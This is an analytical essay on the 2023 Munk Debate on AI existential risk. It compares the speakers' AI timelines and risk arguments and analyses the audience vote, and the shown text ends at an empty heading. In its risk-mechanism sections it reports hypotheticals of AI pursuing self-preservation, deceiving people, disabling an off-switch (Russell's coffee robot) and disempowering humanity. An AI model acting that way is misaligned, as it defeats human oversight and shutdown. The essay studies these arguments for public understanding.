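# Timelines and the 2023 Munk Debate on AI existential risk

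## The debate and how far apart the speakers' timelines were

On 22 June 2023, four scientists debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued against it. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes on the motion before and after the speeches. Support fell by three percentage points, according to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), and the opponents won.

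Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and founder of the research institute Mila, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks). LeCun taught at New York University and was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Mitchell studied AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. In February 2021 she had opposed the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a similar motion in the same series, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021).

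In the seven months before the debate, OpenAI released ChatGPT (November 2022) and GPT-4 (March 2023). Both are built on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text. Later in March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful than GPT-4. Munk Debates' event notice, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), described Tegmark as having spearheaded the letter with Elon Musk. Bengio signed the letter. In May Hinton left Google, warning about the systems that companies were building. At the end of that month Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

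Tegmark spoke first, followed by LeCun, Bengio and Mitchell. Each had six minutes, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* by Karl von Wendt (2023), an observer who sided with Bengio and Tegmark. Short rebuttals came next, then about forty minutes of open discussion moderated by Rudyard Griffiths, and finally closing statements.

### What the motion left open

The motion contains no date, so a person who expects dangerous AI in 2100 could still vote for it, and a person who expects human-level AI next year but trusts engineers to keep it safe could vote against it. It covers AI research in general, not LLMs or any other specific type of system. Griffiths did define "existential threat" for the audience, using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future potential.

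In this field, a timeline is an estimate of when AI with a stated ability will exist, ideally given as probabilities over a range of years. The estimate depends on which ability is meant. Human-level AI matches people across most intellectual tasks, while superhuman AI, as Bengio defined it in June 2023, outperforms them on a vast array of tasks. Takeoff speed is how fast AI would go from the first to the second, and it has no fixed connection to when human-level AI arrives.

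A risk mechanism is a way such machines could do existential harm: people could lose control of them, use them maliciously, or be outcompeted and stripped of power. A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change a person's verdict on the motion. A timeline may or may not be a crux. The speakers' timelines did not divide neatly into early dates for Bengio and Tegmark and late dates for their opponents.

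Griffiths (2023) interviewed all four speakers for The Hub, a Canadian outlet, shortly before the debate. The spoken remarks quoted here come from transcripts of those interviews, not from the debate itself.

### Bengio and Tegmark

Bengio left the fullest record, writing down his estimate three times that summer. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted on 24 June 2023, he said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had cut his estimate for the arrival of superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, or roughly 2028 to 2043 counting from the debate. He had been more skeptical in an interview from around 2016, excerpted in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, where he complained that some people were "grossly overestimating the progress" and said of the way machines then learned, "We're missing something big."

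Bengio explained the change most fully in August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. His first response to ChatGPT was to look for its failures, and he found them. But within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its failures did. He concluded that the best systems were mostly passing the Turing test (a judge in a text conversation can no longer reliably tell machine from human), which he had not expected so soon.

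Then GPT-4 came out and was visibly better at system 2 thinking, the slow and deliberate kind. Bengio thought the improvement probably came from more computing power, longer training and more or better data, rather than from a fundamental change in design. He still believed that AI reasoning was missing something, as he had said in his papers. But he had spent more than two years on a method that might supply it, and he knew that other groups with a lot of money were working on the same problem.

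These reasons are not equally strong. Anyone could check the language ability and the gains from scale. The hope of an early breakthrough in reasoning depended partly on his view of his own research programme, and researchers are not the most reliable judges of how close their own programmes are to working. He allowed for that, acknowledging in the FAQ that there might be another obstacle, not yet visible, beyond the known ones.

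Taken strictly, Bengio's figures also conflict. In June he was 95% confident that superhuman AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years, and in August he was 90% confident of the same range for human-level AI. Superhuman AI can hardly arrive before human-level AI, so he should have been at least as confident of seeing human-level AI by 2043 as of seeing superhuman AI by then. But if he split the remaining probability evenly between earlier and later arrival, the June statement leaves a 2.5% chance that superhuman AI arrives after 2043, and the August statement leaves a 5% chance that human-level AI does.

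Whether a forecast refers to human-level or superhuman AI probably matters little here. Bengio, following Hinton, held that the principles of human-level intelligence, run on digital hardware, would give superhuman ability more or less automatically, because computers can share what they learn vastly faster than people can talk. If so, the two would arrive at nearly the same time. His percentages look like rounded judgements. Before the debate he was even less precise, saying that smarter-than-human AI "could come in just a few years", that preparation should start "whether it's three years or 30 years", and that "I don't really know when it's going to happen."

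Von Wendt at first wrote that Bengio put the probability of existential catastrophe at 10 to 50%. A commenter, evidently Bengio himself, explained that the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop, among reinforcement-learning researchers who mostly knew little or nothing about AI safety.

Tegmark's timeline is harder to place because the most striking date he mentioned was not his own. He told Griffiths it was nonsense to call these early days when many people expected "superhuman intelligence in two years, or maybe even next year". He called the matter "very imminent" but did not endorse either date. He pointed out that only three years earlier, most AI researchers had wrongly thought mastery of language was decades off. He objected to people admitting they didn't know when superhuman AI would come while being certain it was far away. His argument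 was about how little anyone knew and doesn't support a forecast of 2024 or 2025, though a listener could easily have come away with that forecast.

### LeCun

The common impression that LeCun put human-level AI many years off is well founded. He had told the *Wall Street Journal* that researchers were still decades from machines that match human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). Shortly before the debate, he told the BBC that essential concepts were missing and would take years, if not decades, to arrive (interview reprinted in 21st Century Chronicle).

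The phrase "not anytime soon" is weaker evidence about his timeline than it looks. He told Griffiths that the best current systems could barely run for an hour without crashing, and that these systems were not going to take over the world, replicate themselves and grow ever more intelligent, "at least not anytime soon". The phrase is about when machines might take over and leaves open when AI might reach human level. He also dismissed as science fiction the idea that a machine could surpass human intelligence as soon as it was switched on, but that is a claim about takeoff speed, and someone who expects a slow takeoff can still expect it to begin next year.

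LeCun firmly claimed that nobody had yet invented an architecture capable of human-level AI, and he compared asking how to make it safe to asking for safe turbojets in 1930. The comparison gives little indication of how long the wait would be, since a turbojet aircraft first flew in 1939, nine years later.

Other evidence puts LeCun closer to Bengio. In April 2023, in a public conversation with the computer scientist Andrew Ng about the pause letter, LeCun said he had no doubt that machines would equal or surpass people in every domain within the next few decades, though not tomorrow. When Griffiths asked him about Hinton, LeCun said his old friend had lowered his estimate from 50 or 100 years to perhaps 20. LeCun did not dispute the new estimate and went straight on to challenge the idea that an intelligent system would want to dominate.

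LeCun's opponents counted him among those who had revised their timelines. Tegmark thought LeCun had "shortened his timelines a bit, but he should speak for himself". Bengio told Griffiths that LeCun was one of the experts who believed smarter-than-human AI could be just a few years away. A month later, in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, prepared for a US Senate subcommittee, Bengio (2023) stated that he, Hinton and LeCun all now considered a few years to a couple of decades a plausible timeframe for human-level AI. He added that he and LeCun both thought the field had mostly worked out intuition but still lacked parts of reasoning, whereas Hinton believed the necessary ingredients were probably already known.

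Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who favoured the motion, similarly wrote after the debate that LeCun seemed to accept that human-level AI might arrive in 5 to 20 years. These accounts are weaker evidence than a range from LeCun himself would be, because Bengio had a reason to enlist a famous opponent and Byrnes was reporting an impression. LeCun's own phrases, "years, if not decades" and "the next few decades", extend beyond 20 years and suggest a later midpoint, but they overlap with much of Bengio's range. If LeCun thinks human-level AI may well come within two decades, he has not ruled it out for the foreseeable future.

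LeCun and Bengio did disagree about the significance of LLMs. Chatbots had led Bengio to shorten his estimate by decades, but LeCun told Griffiths they were "not particularly surprising" conceptually, because the real advances had come two or three years earlier and only the public had missed them. He conceded to TIME that people in the field, himself included, had been surprised by how well LLMs worked, but he denied that making them bigger was the way forward. He told Griffiths, "My bet is that within five years, those autoregressive LLMs will disappear". He expected better systems to replace them, which would be more controllable and perhaps able to reason and plan.

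"Autoregressive" means that the model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time and feeds each back in before choosing the next. LeCun had put the bet more sharply in a talk the month before. In five years "no one in their right mind" would use such models, according to a listener's notes, bitdribble's *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023). The notes also give his reason, which is that the process drifts away from the correct answer exponentially. In its simplest form the argument runs like this. Let *e* be the chance that any one word takes the answer off the path of correct answers, and assume that the errors are independent and that the model never recovers. The chance that an answer of *n* words is still correct is then

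(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

If *e*, the chance of an error at each word, is 1%, a 100-word answer stays correct about 37% of the time, and a 500-word answer less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that the architecture could not be repaired. The argument is weak because it assumes that a model never recovers from an error and that its error rate stays constant. The formula doesn't apply to a model that notices a mistake and corrects it three sentences later, or to one whose error rate falls as the context grows.

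LeCun was betting against one route to human-level AI, not against its early arrival. If anything, the bet implies a short timeline. He expected LLMs to be replaced by the middle of 2028, and he thought their replacements might reason and plan, which is close to what both he and Bengio believed was missing. A sceptic about LLMs would have a long timeline if he also thought every other approach was stuck, but LeCun thought he had a promising approach of his own, which he admitted nobody had built yet.

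### Mitchell

Mitchell gave no number, telling Griffiths there was "no way I could possibly answer" what AI would be like in 500 years. But she did not believe that "in any near future" AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in every aspect of work and life, and she saw no evidence for such a change. According to Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording that sometimes mixes up the speakers, she also limited her case on stage to "the foreseeable future". Von Wendt took her to mean that AI would remain below human ability for a long time.

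Mitchell's timeline is unclear. The other three speakers' dates all fell between the near future and 2523, and she never said how far into that period her confidence extended. Her reasons suggest a long timeline. She argued that people learn from infancy by acting on the world, and that much of this knowledge is never written down, so a model trained passively on text cannot acquire it. LeCun made much the same complaint about LLMs, but he expected other methods to fill the gap fairly soon. As Byrnes read her, Mitchell had no more faith in LeCun's programme than in the chatbots.

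The widest gap in timelines was probably between the two speakers who opposed the motion. In the table, "quoted" marks a speaker's own words and "inferred" marks what others concluded about that speaker.

| Speaker | Quoted | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | "5 to 20 years": superhuman AI at 95% confidence in June, human-level AI at 90% in August (Bengio; Bengio) | Nothing needed |
| Tegmark | Other people expect superhuman AI "in two years, or maybe even next year" (Griffiths) | Superhuman AI possible in 5 to 20 years (Byrnes) |
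| LeCun | "we're missing essential components"; LLMs gone "within five years" (Griffiths) | Human-level AI in a few years to a couple of decades (Bengio); in 5 to 20 years (Byrnes) |
| Mitchell | Not "in any near future" (Griffiths) | AI below human level "for a long time" (von Wendt); no figure |

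## Whether each speaker's case depended on timing

A speaker's case depended on timing if different dates would have changed their verdict on the motion, with their other beliefs held fixed. Testing this means supposing that superhuman AI is further off than Bengio and Tegmark thought, or that human-level AI is closer than LeCun and Mitchell thought. The result depends on how each speaker thought the harm would or would not come about.

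### The risk mechanisms and the replies

Tegmark told Griffiths that AI could pose an existential risk in three ways. In the first, rogue AI, a system relentlessly pursues a goal that doesn't quite match ours, and people die as a by-product, much as species died out when people cut down rainforest for money. In the second, malicious use, an obedient AI serves someone who wants to kill as many people as possible. The third, which he thought the most obvious and remarkably little discussed, requires no malice or technical failure. Companies run by AI outcompete companies run by people, AI-run armies and governments do the same, and people end up neither in control nor economically useful.

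Bengio said a rogue system's bad behaviour would come from trying to preserve itself, a useful subgoal because a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist. To survive, it may need to control its surroundings and perhaps fool the people in them.

Stuart Russell had put this idea in simple mathematical form in a 2019 Facebook exchange with LeCun and Bengio, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. He imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who might switch it off first, and a button that disables the person. If the person switches the robot off with probability *p* and the coffee is worth 1, the robot's expected reward is 1 − *p* for leaving the person alone and 1 for pressing the button. It therefore presses the button whenever *p* is above zero, without needing hatred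 or a survival instinct.

LeCun replied that leaving out safeguards would be like building a car without brakes. In the same notation, a safeguard is a penalty *c* for pressing the button, and the robot then presses it only if *p* is greater than *c*. A big enough penalty solves the toy problem, but Russell saw no hope of working out the right objective in advance for real systems. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years earlier, which he took as proof that engineers can correct a wrong objective. Russell thought the example proved that capable engineers had given a powerful system the wrong objective.

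LeCun made much the same case in 2023. He told Griffiths that baboons and chimpanzees seek dominance because they are social species with hierarchies, while orangutans have no desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had distinguished intelligence from the drive to dominate in *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019). He now also proposed a design called objective-driven AI, in which a system plans its actions to satisfy built-in objectives and safety constraints. According to Video Highlight, engineers would begin with something about as smart as a mouse and make it behave before building anything smarter. He argued that if bad actors had powerful AI, the more numerous and better-funded good actors would have more powerful AI, and that if AI could not be made safe, people would drop it, as they had dropped nuclear-powered cars.

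Bengio doubted that people would reliably stop. In his FAQ, he cited the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

Mitchell thought misuse was the only plausible route, but didn't think AI gave people a new way to destroy humanity. An attack would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology, and she told Griffiths that this complexity makes society resilient. She also called it a fallacy to imagine a machine that is smarter than people in every respect but lacks the common sense to see that fixing the climate doesn't mean removing the humans. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* reports that she had already argued in 2021 that a truly intelligent machine would understand what people meant.

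Bengio answered that a machine may understand what people want and still not do it. Byrnes divided common sense into knowing facts and caring about what is right, and pointed out that some human sociopaths know plenty of facts but don't care about what is right. Mitchell probably knew this argument. A commenter on Byrnes's post about the debate, *Munk AI debate confusions and possible cruxes*, noted that Mitchell was aware of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal.

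None of these arguments contains a date. If any speaker's case depended on timing, it was because timing affected how much that speaker thought the arguments mattered.

### Bengio and Tegmark with later dates

Bengio's own history is the best evidence that timing mattered. Before 2023 he had read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* and understood the argument about misaligned goals but, as he recalled in August, he thought the danger potentially relevant "only in a distant future". The Facebook exchange from 2019 supports his memory. In it he summarised both sides, said it wasn't clear that anyone could solve the problem, and added that such machines were "not for tomorrow". By the Toronto debate in June 2023, his argument was much the same but his timeline was much shorter.

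Two of Bengio's other beliefs changed along with his timeline, so it is hard to isolate the effect of timing on his case. He had come to think that digital hardware would carry AI past human ability almost automatically, and further reading had convinced him that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He also hadn't agreed with LeCun in 2019. He found the danger hard to rule out and wanted more research on it, and he suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio might well have voted for the motion in 2019. The closer date certainly made the problem more urgent to him, but it may not have changed his verdict.

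Before the debate he told Griffiths that he would worry even if superhuman AI were 20 years away, because societies adapt slowly, as they have to climate change, so he wanted preparation to start at once, whatever the date. This reason gets weaker as the date moves further out. If society needs 30 years to prepare and has 300, it can wait a while before starting. His concern could still apply if superhuman AI were decades away, but slow adaptation alone wouldn't justify the same urgency if it were centuries away.

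Byrnes complained that Bengio came close to conceding on stage that concern about existential risk requires a timeline of under 20 years, though Byrnes wasn't sure Bengio believed it. Byrnes thought timing was irrelevant to the motion. He argued that if astronomers found a giant meteor due to hit the Earth in 2123, nobody would object to calling it an existential threat. He was right about the motion's wording. But astronomers can calculate an orbit a century ahead, and nobody can predict AI that far ahead, so a listener who isn't worried about a danger in 2123 may simply distrust the forecast.

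Tegmark's case depended on dates even less. He told Griffiths it had always been obvious to him that people could lose control of AI vastly smarter than themselves, and he cited Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that they probably would. On stage, according to Video Highlight, he argued that superhuman AI would disempower people even if it took 300 years to arrive. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work, but superhuman AI would leave them no other work to move to. He used the near dates to argue separately that society could not risk letting companies regulate themselves for ten more years.

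### LeCun with an earlier date

LeCun's case depends little on how soon human-level AI arrives. He told Griffiths that Hinton had begun to worry only after revising his timeline, whereas "some of us" had considered the consequences for a long time and disagreed about the drive to dominate. By LeCun's account, timing changed Hinton's mind but wasn't their main disagreement.

LeCun's step-by-step method requires a slow takeoff, because engineers can correct each system before building the next only if the next one isn't vastly more capable. Bengio feared that someone might find a better algorithm, run it on existing computing power, and get a system far more intelligent than humans or than every other AI. Tegmark objected on stage that repeated correction works for weaker technologies, but not when a single mistake could be the last. Both objections depend on the size of the steps rather than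 their date, so LeCun's method would fail if a sudden jump came in 2090 but might work even if a slow climb began in 2025.

The two questions are partly linked. LeCun compared AI to turbojets, which he said took decades of hard engineering to make safe. If advanced AI arrived early, there would be less time for the same kind of work on it.

LeCun's case depended more on which kind of AI would reach human level first than on when. He told Griffiths that current LLMs were "intrinsically unsafe", and that if scaling them up produced human-level AI, it would be unsafe too. He wasn't worried, because he expected a safer design to replace them. If he had come to believe that LLMs would reach human level first, he would have lost his main reason for confidence, whatever the year, and would have had to rely on people refusing to build or use them. Since LLMs were also the main reason for Bengio's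 shorter timeline, an argument about the path to human-level AI could easily sound like an argument about its date.

Byrnes likewise thought LeCun's main crux was technical. LeCun believed he knew, at least in outline, how to build a human-level AI that would stay subservient, but Byrnes believed the design would produce an AI that pursued its own interests with no regard for people. If LeCun accepted that, he would also have to give up his answer to malicious use, because the good actors would have no safe AI to defend themselves with.

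The speakers also disagreed about what to count as a threat, which a shorter timeline would not have settled. Byrnes compared the threat to fire in a city. Fires rarely spread across a whole city, so an outside observer may not see a big problem, but the fire chief thinks about them constantly because the fire department keeps them from spreading. LeCun included future safety work in his forecast and concluded that the threat was negligible. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to acknowledge the threat so that the work would happen. On stage, Bengio told LeCun that proposing a solution meant admitting there was a problem.

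### Mitchell with an earlier date

According to a viewer who wrote up the debate in October 2025, Mitchell mainly argued that superhuman AI is too far off to take seriously now, while LeCun mainly argued that engineers can make AI safe by trial and correction, without a fast takeoff. The viewer would have preferred to see LeCun paired with someone who shared his position.

Von Wendt had found much the same split in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, which includes a table of how he understood each speaker's position. He lists Mitchell's answer on both rogue AI and human disempowerment as AI staying below human ability for a long time. He lists LeCun's answers as people not building unsafe AI and AI always being docile, neither of which has a date. In a later comment, von Wendt wrote that Mitchell's claim about the foreseeable future directly contradicted LeCun. He also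 first entered the 10 to 50% probability of superhuman AI in the table as a probability of catastrophe, which shows how easily the two can be confused.

The table is a paraphrase by someone who favoured the motion, but the interview supports it on disempowerment. Griffiths asked Mitchell about a world in which people hand over more and more decisions because AI makes better ones. Her answer, which included the remark about the near future and the point that people are a big part of what AI is, depends on timing. Her appeal to resilience wouldn't easily replace that answer, because she described society's layers of complexity as protection against a sudden shock, and Tegmark's third route is gradual.

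Mitchell's case against the other two routes depended less on timing. An earlier date wouldn't affect her argument that a superintelligent machine would understand people's intentions. Her argument that society is resilient to malicious use could also hold, although Bengio questioned whether defences developed against humans would work against something more intelligent.

Byrnes listed four propositions that he would try to persuade Mitchell of, and two were about time. He argued that nobody should be 99% confident that a given advance in AI is more than 30 years away, and that 30 years is still part of the foreseeable future, since people plan cities and save for retirement over such periods. The third proposition was his distinction between knowing what people value and caring about it. In the fourth, about evidence, he argued that astronomers who saw an alien fleet approaching would have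 reason to worry about extinction even without an empirically tested model of what aliens do.

Tim Scarfe and David Foster, discussing the debate on the podcast MLST, thought Mitchell's demand for evidence was reasonable and agreed with her that the existential risk scenarios were speculation. They faulted Tegmark for not giving a credible mechanism and Bengio for assuming that machines would want to preserve themselves. But they thought the question was how and when machines might surpass people, not whether they would.

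The crux test is hard to apply cleanly to Mitchell because her timeline could hardly change while her other beliefs stayed the same. She wanted evidence from actual systems, so a system that came close to human-level AI would be most likely to convince her that it was near. That system would also give her new evidence about how such machines behave.

### A worked example with Bengio's formula

Bengio proposed a way to separate these judgements. His FAQ asks readers to put probabilities on four statements, all on the assumption that regulation doesn't change in any relevant way:

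- PA is the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- PB is the probability, given A, that someone will intentionally give such an AI a goal that would be catastrophic if it succeeded.
- PC is the probability, given A, that someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of self-preservation.
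- PD is the probability that existing defences will prevent a catastrophe even if A happens and then B or C does.

He combined them as

risk = PA × (1 − (1 − PB)(1 − PC)) × (1 − PD).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. The last term is the chance that the defences fail.

The inputs below are invented. None of the speakers gave them. The two sceptical rows only imitate the structure of LeCun's and Mitchell's arguments.

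| Invented position | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 26% |
| LeCun-like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.025% |
| Mitchell-like | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.025% |

The LeCun-like sceptic thinks superhuman AI may well arrive within ten years but trusts the defences almost completely. The Mitchell-like sceptic trusts the defences less but thinks such AI is very unlikely to arrive in that time. Both reach the same estimate of the risk, about 1,040 times lower than that of the concerned position.

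The formula multiplies its terms, so the gap between the concerned position and each sceptical one is also a product. For the LeCun-like sceptic, it is roughly 1.4 (from PA) × 1.5 (from PB and PC) × 500 (from PD). For the Mitchell-like sceptic, it is 70 × 1.5 × 10. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, so each term has a share of the gap. PA accounts for about 5% of the gap with the LeCun-like sceptic and 61% of the gap with the Mitchell-like one.

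The crux test raises PA to 0.7 and leaves the other values unchanged. The LeCun-like risk rises to only 0.035%, while the Mitchell-like risk rises to 1.8%, which is much harder to call negligible. But if the LeCun-like sceptic keeps the same timeline and accepts Byrnes's technical objection, so that PC and PD both become 0.5, the risk rises to 19%.

LeCun himself was probably less worried than his row suggests. He compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at 1 in 100 million, according to a comment by von Wendt. If LeCun's total were that low and PA stayed at 0.5, timing would explain only about 2% of the gap.

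The ten-year limit in PA makes timing look more important than it would over a longer period. If the limit were a century and the Mitchell-like PA rose to 0.5, her risk would be 1.3%, while the LeCun-like risk could never exceed 0.05%, even if superhuman AI were certain. The limit also affects Bengio's risk. If he spread his 95% confidence evenly over the range of 5 to 20 years, he would give superhuman AI about a 34% chance of arriving within ten years and a 97.5% chance within 20, before allowing for the condition about cost. With the concerned position's other inputs unchanged, the risk would be 13% over ten years and 37% over 20.

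In the formula, the defences are also equally good whenever superhuman AI arrives, though a later date would give people more time to improve them. The formula leaves out Tegmark's third route, in which people lose control without anyone giving an AI a harmful goal. Bengio's "catastrophe" is also broader than the motion's "existential threat", since it includes severe damage to democracy and human rights.

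## What the audience vote can and cannot show

Before the speeches, audience members scanned a QR code and voted on their phones. Griffiths announced that 67% supported the motion and 33% opposed it. He also asked whether the debate might change their minds, and 92% said it might. He called that figure extraordinary and possibly a record for the series.

The voting system broke down when the audience tried to vote again at the end. According to Video Highlight, Griffiths asked for a show of hands instead, promised to email every ticket buyer a ballot within 24 hours, and called the debate a draw for now. The show of hands was largely inconclusive. In *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, von Wendt counted the hands he could see in the recording, all from people sitting behind the stage, and got almost a tie.

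Von Wendt's post gives the result that circulated first, 61% to 39%. A commenter there later pointed out that the organisers had updated their page to 64% to 36%, which is the published result. The commenter and Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, a blog post from the following week, both put the opponents' gain at four points, while Munk Debates lists three. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, a fall from 67.4% to 63.6% is 3.8 points, which rounds to four, but the rounded percentages, 67% and 64%, are three points apart.

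The organisers give the win to the side that gains support during the debate, even if the other side has the majority. LeCun and Mitchell therefore won with 36% of the vote. Under a simple majority rule, Bengio and Tegmark could have lost the support of a sixth of the audience and still won.

Three points is a small swing for this series. In the 32 other main-stage debates with a vote between 2008 and November 2026, the median swing was six points. Nineteen had a larger swing than the AI debate and twelve a smaller one. The two debates before it, on Russia's security interests and on trust in the mainstream media, had swings of 16 and 19 points. The organisers had also miscounted before. In 2018 they announced that Steve Bannon had won people over to populism, then corrected the result to no change.

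### Chance and turnout

Whether three points could be chance depends on how many people voted, and the organisers published only percentages. Roy Thomson Hall seats about 2,600 people and Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) describes the debate as sold out, so 2,500 is a plausible, if generous, guess for the first vote. Suppose that 1,000 people answered the email, which is purely an assumption. If the two votes were independent random samples, the standard error of the swing (the typical size of a difference due to chance) would be

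√(0.67 × 0.33 / 2,500 + 0.64 × 0.36 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018,

or 1.8 percentage points. Dividing the three-point swing by this gives z ≈ 1.7. The usual threshold is 1.96, which chance alone would exceed, in one direction or the other, 5% of the time. On these assumptions, the swing falls short.

The three-point fall narrowly misses statistical significance, and small changes to the inputs would change that result. The threshold is a swing of 3.5 points, so an unrounded fall of 3.8 would be significant and one of 2.2 would not. With about 1,600 emailed ballots instead of 1,000, three points would be enough. The 61% figure that circulated first would have easily passed the threshold, with a z of about 3.3.

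The test also treats the two votes as coming from different people, when many of the same people presumably voted twice. For matched voters, the right comparison is between those who switched in each direction. If *a* people move from supporting the motion to opposing it and *b* people move the other way, then

*z* = (*a* − *b*) / √(*a* + *b*).

Among 1,000 people who voted both times, a three-point swing means that 30 more people switched one way than the other (*a* − *b* = 30). The published percentages don't show how many people switched in total. If 100 did, z is 3 and chance is an unlikely explanation. If 400 did, z is 1.5 and chance is a plausible one.

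Turnout is a bigger problem, because it could produce the whole swing without anyone changing their mind. Of 2,500 first voters, 1,675 would have supported the motion and 825 would have opposed it. If 38% of the supporters and 44% of the opponents answered the email, the second vote would be about 637 to 363, which rounds to 64% to 36%. A gap of that size in response rates seems entirely possible, and it could just as well have run the other way and hidden a larger swing. The ballots also went to ticket buyers, so people whose tickets were bought by someone else may not have received one. Those who did vote had time to discuss the debate first.

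### How many people changed their minds

Six days after the event, Munk Debates (2023) posted a notice stating that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. This is mistaken, because three percentage points is the net change after switches in opposite directions cancel out.

If the same people voted both times, the totals allow anything from 3% to 69% of them to have switched. At the low end, 3% moved from supporting the motion to opposing it and everyone else kept their position. At the high end, all 33% who began as opponents became supporters, and 36% moved the other way. It would be absurd to think 69% of a real audience switched, but 10% or 20% could have. A commenter on von Wendt's post noted that 92% had said they could change their minds and concluded that they largely hadn't, but the totals don't support that conclusion.

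Matching each person's two answers would have shown how many people in Toronto changed their vote. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) did this for a Harvard talk about AI and human extinction. About 180 people attended, 129 answered a survey beforehand and 113 afterwards, but only 89 could be matched. Those 89 chose among seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming that companies went largely unimpeded. The share who put it at 40% or more rose eight points, from 57% to 65%, but 35 of the 89 (39%) changed their answer, 29 upward and 6 downward. Moving to a neighbouring range is easier than changing sides on a motion, so the share who changed their vote in Toronto was probably lower than 39%, though probably higher than 3%.

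### Why voters might have moved

Even if the debate did reduce support for the motion by three points, there is no way to tell how much timelines had to do with it, because the organisers never asked voters for their reasons. In Munk Debates' *Friday Focus* (2023), a podcast released the next day, Griffiths and the political scientist Janice Gross Stein discussed which arguments had most affected the audience, but they had no ballot data to answer that question.

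Some voters may have come to think that superhuman AI was too far off to worry about, as Mitchell argued. Others may have accepted LeCun's view that engineers would keep it under control, whenever it came. Mitchell also argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from disinformation, bias and other present harms. A voter persuaded by this could have opposed the motion to protest the focus on extinction, without changing their mind about when superhuman AI would arrive or how dangerous it would be.

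The speakers' manner may also have affected the vote. Von Wendt speculated that Mitchell's dismissiveness made LeCun look like the moderate on stage, so undecided people sided with him. He also thought the opponents' appeals to past technology scares were easier to follow than arguments about the goals of machines. One commenter thought Mitchell simply came across as confident, which audiences tend to like.

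The motion's meaning also shifted during the evening. According to Video Highlight's summary, Griffiths gave Bostrom's definition of existential risk only after the rebuttals, so people cast their first vote without it. Someone who had taken "existential threat" to mean a very serious danger might have voted no once it meant extinction or permanent ruin. Tegmark encouraged yes votes in his closing statement by telling voters that any probability above zero was enough. His opponents called the risk negligible but didn't put it at zero, so a voter who adopted Tegmark's standard could agree with nearly everything they said and still support the motion.

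Confusion alone could have had the same effect. If the debate left a representative 18% of the audience so unsure that they voted at random on the second ballot, support would fall from 67% to 64% without either side having persuaded anyone.

Viewers could change their minds for mixed reasons. One who commented on von Wendt's post had moved towards Bengio, mostly because the other side's points were familiar and the viewer already agreed with them. The viewer thought Bengio made a few good points, including that LLMs worked better than most people had expected, which left less time to adapt. But the viewer still thought LeCun and Mitchell were right about intelligence and the desire for power. A single yes-or-no question can't show that someone expects a shorter timeline but still doubts the risk mechanism.

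To separate the two, the organisers would have had to put questions like these to the same people before and after the debate:

1. By what year is superhuman AI as likely as not to exist, if ever?
2. If it arrived in 2033, how likely would it be to cause human extinction or permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential?
3. If it arrived in 2100, how likely would that be?

A voter whose first answer moved later while the other two stayed the same would have changed only their timeline. If the second and third answers both fell, the voter would have become less afraid of the technology itself. The gap between those two answers would show how much the voter thought extra time would help. The first question isn't too hard for the public. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a survey in which Swedes answered separate questions about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) would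 come and when.

In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024), the median American respondent in 2023 expected AGI in two years, and 63% supported a ban on smarter-than-human AI. If the Toronto audience held similar views, many people arrived with timelines shorter than Bengio's 5 to 20 years.

### Experiments on dates and warnings

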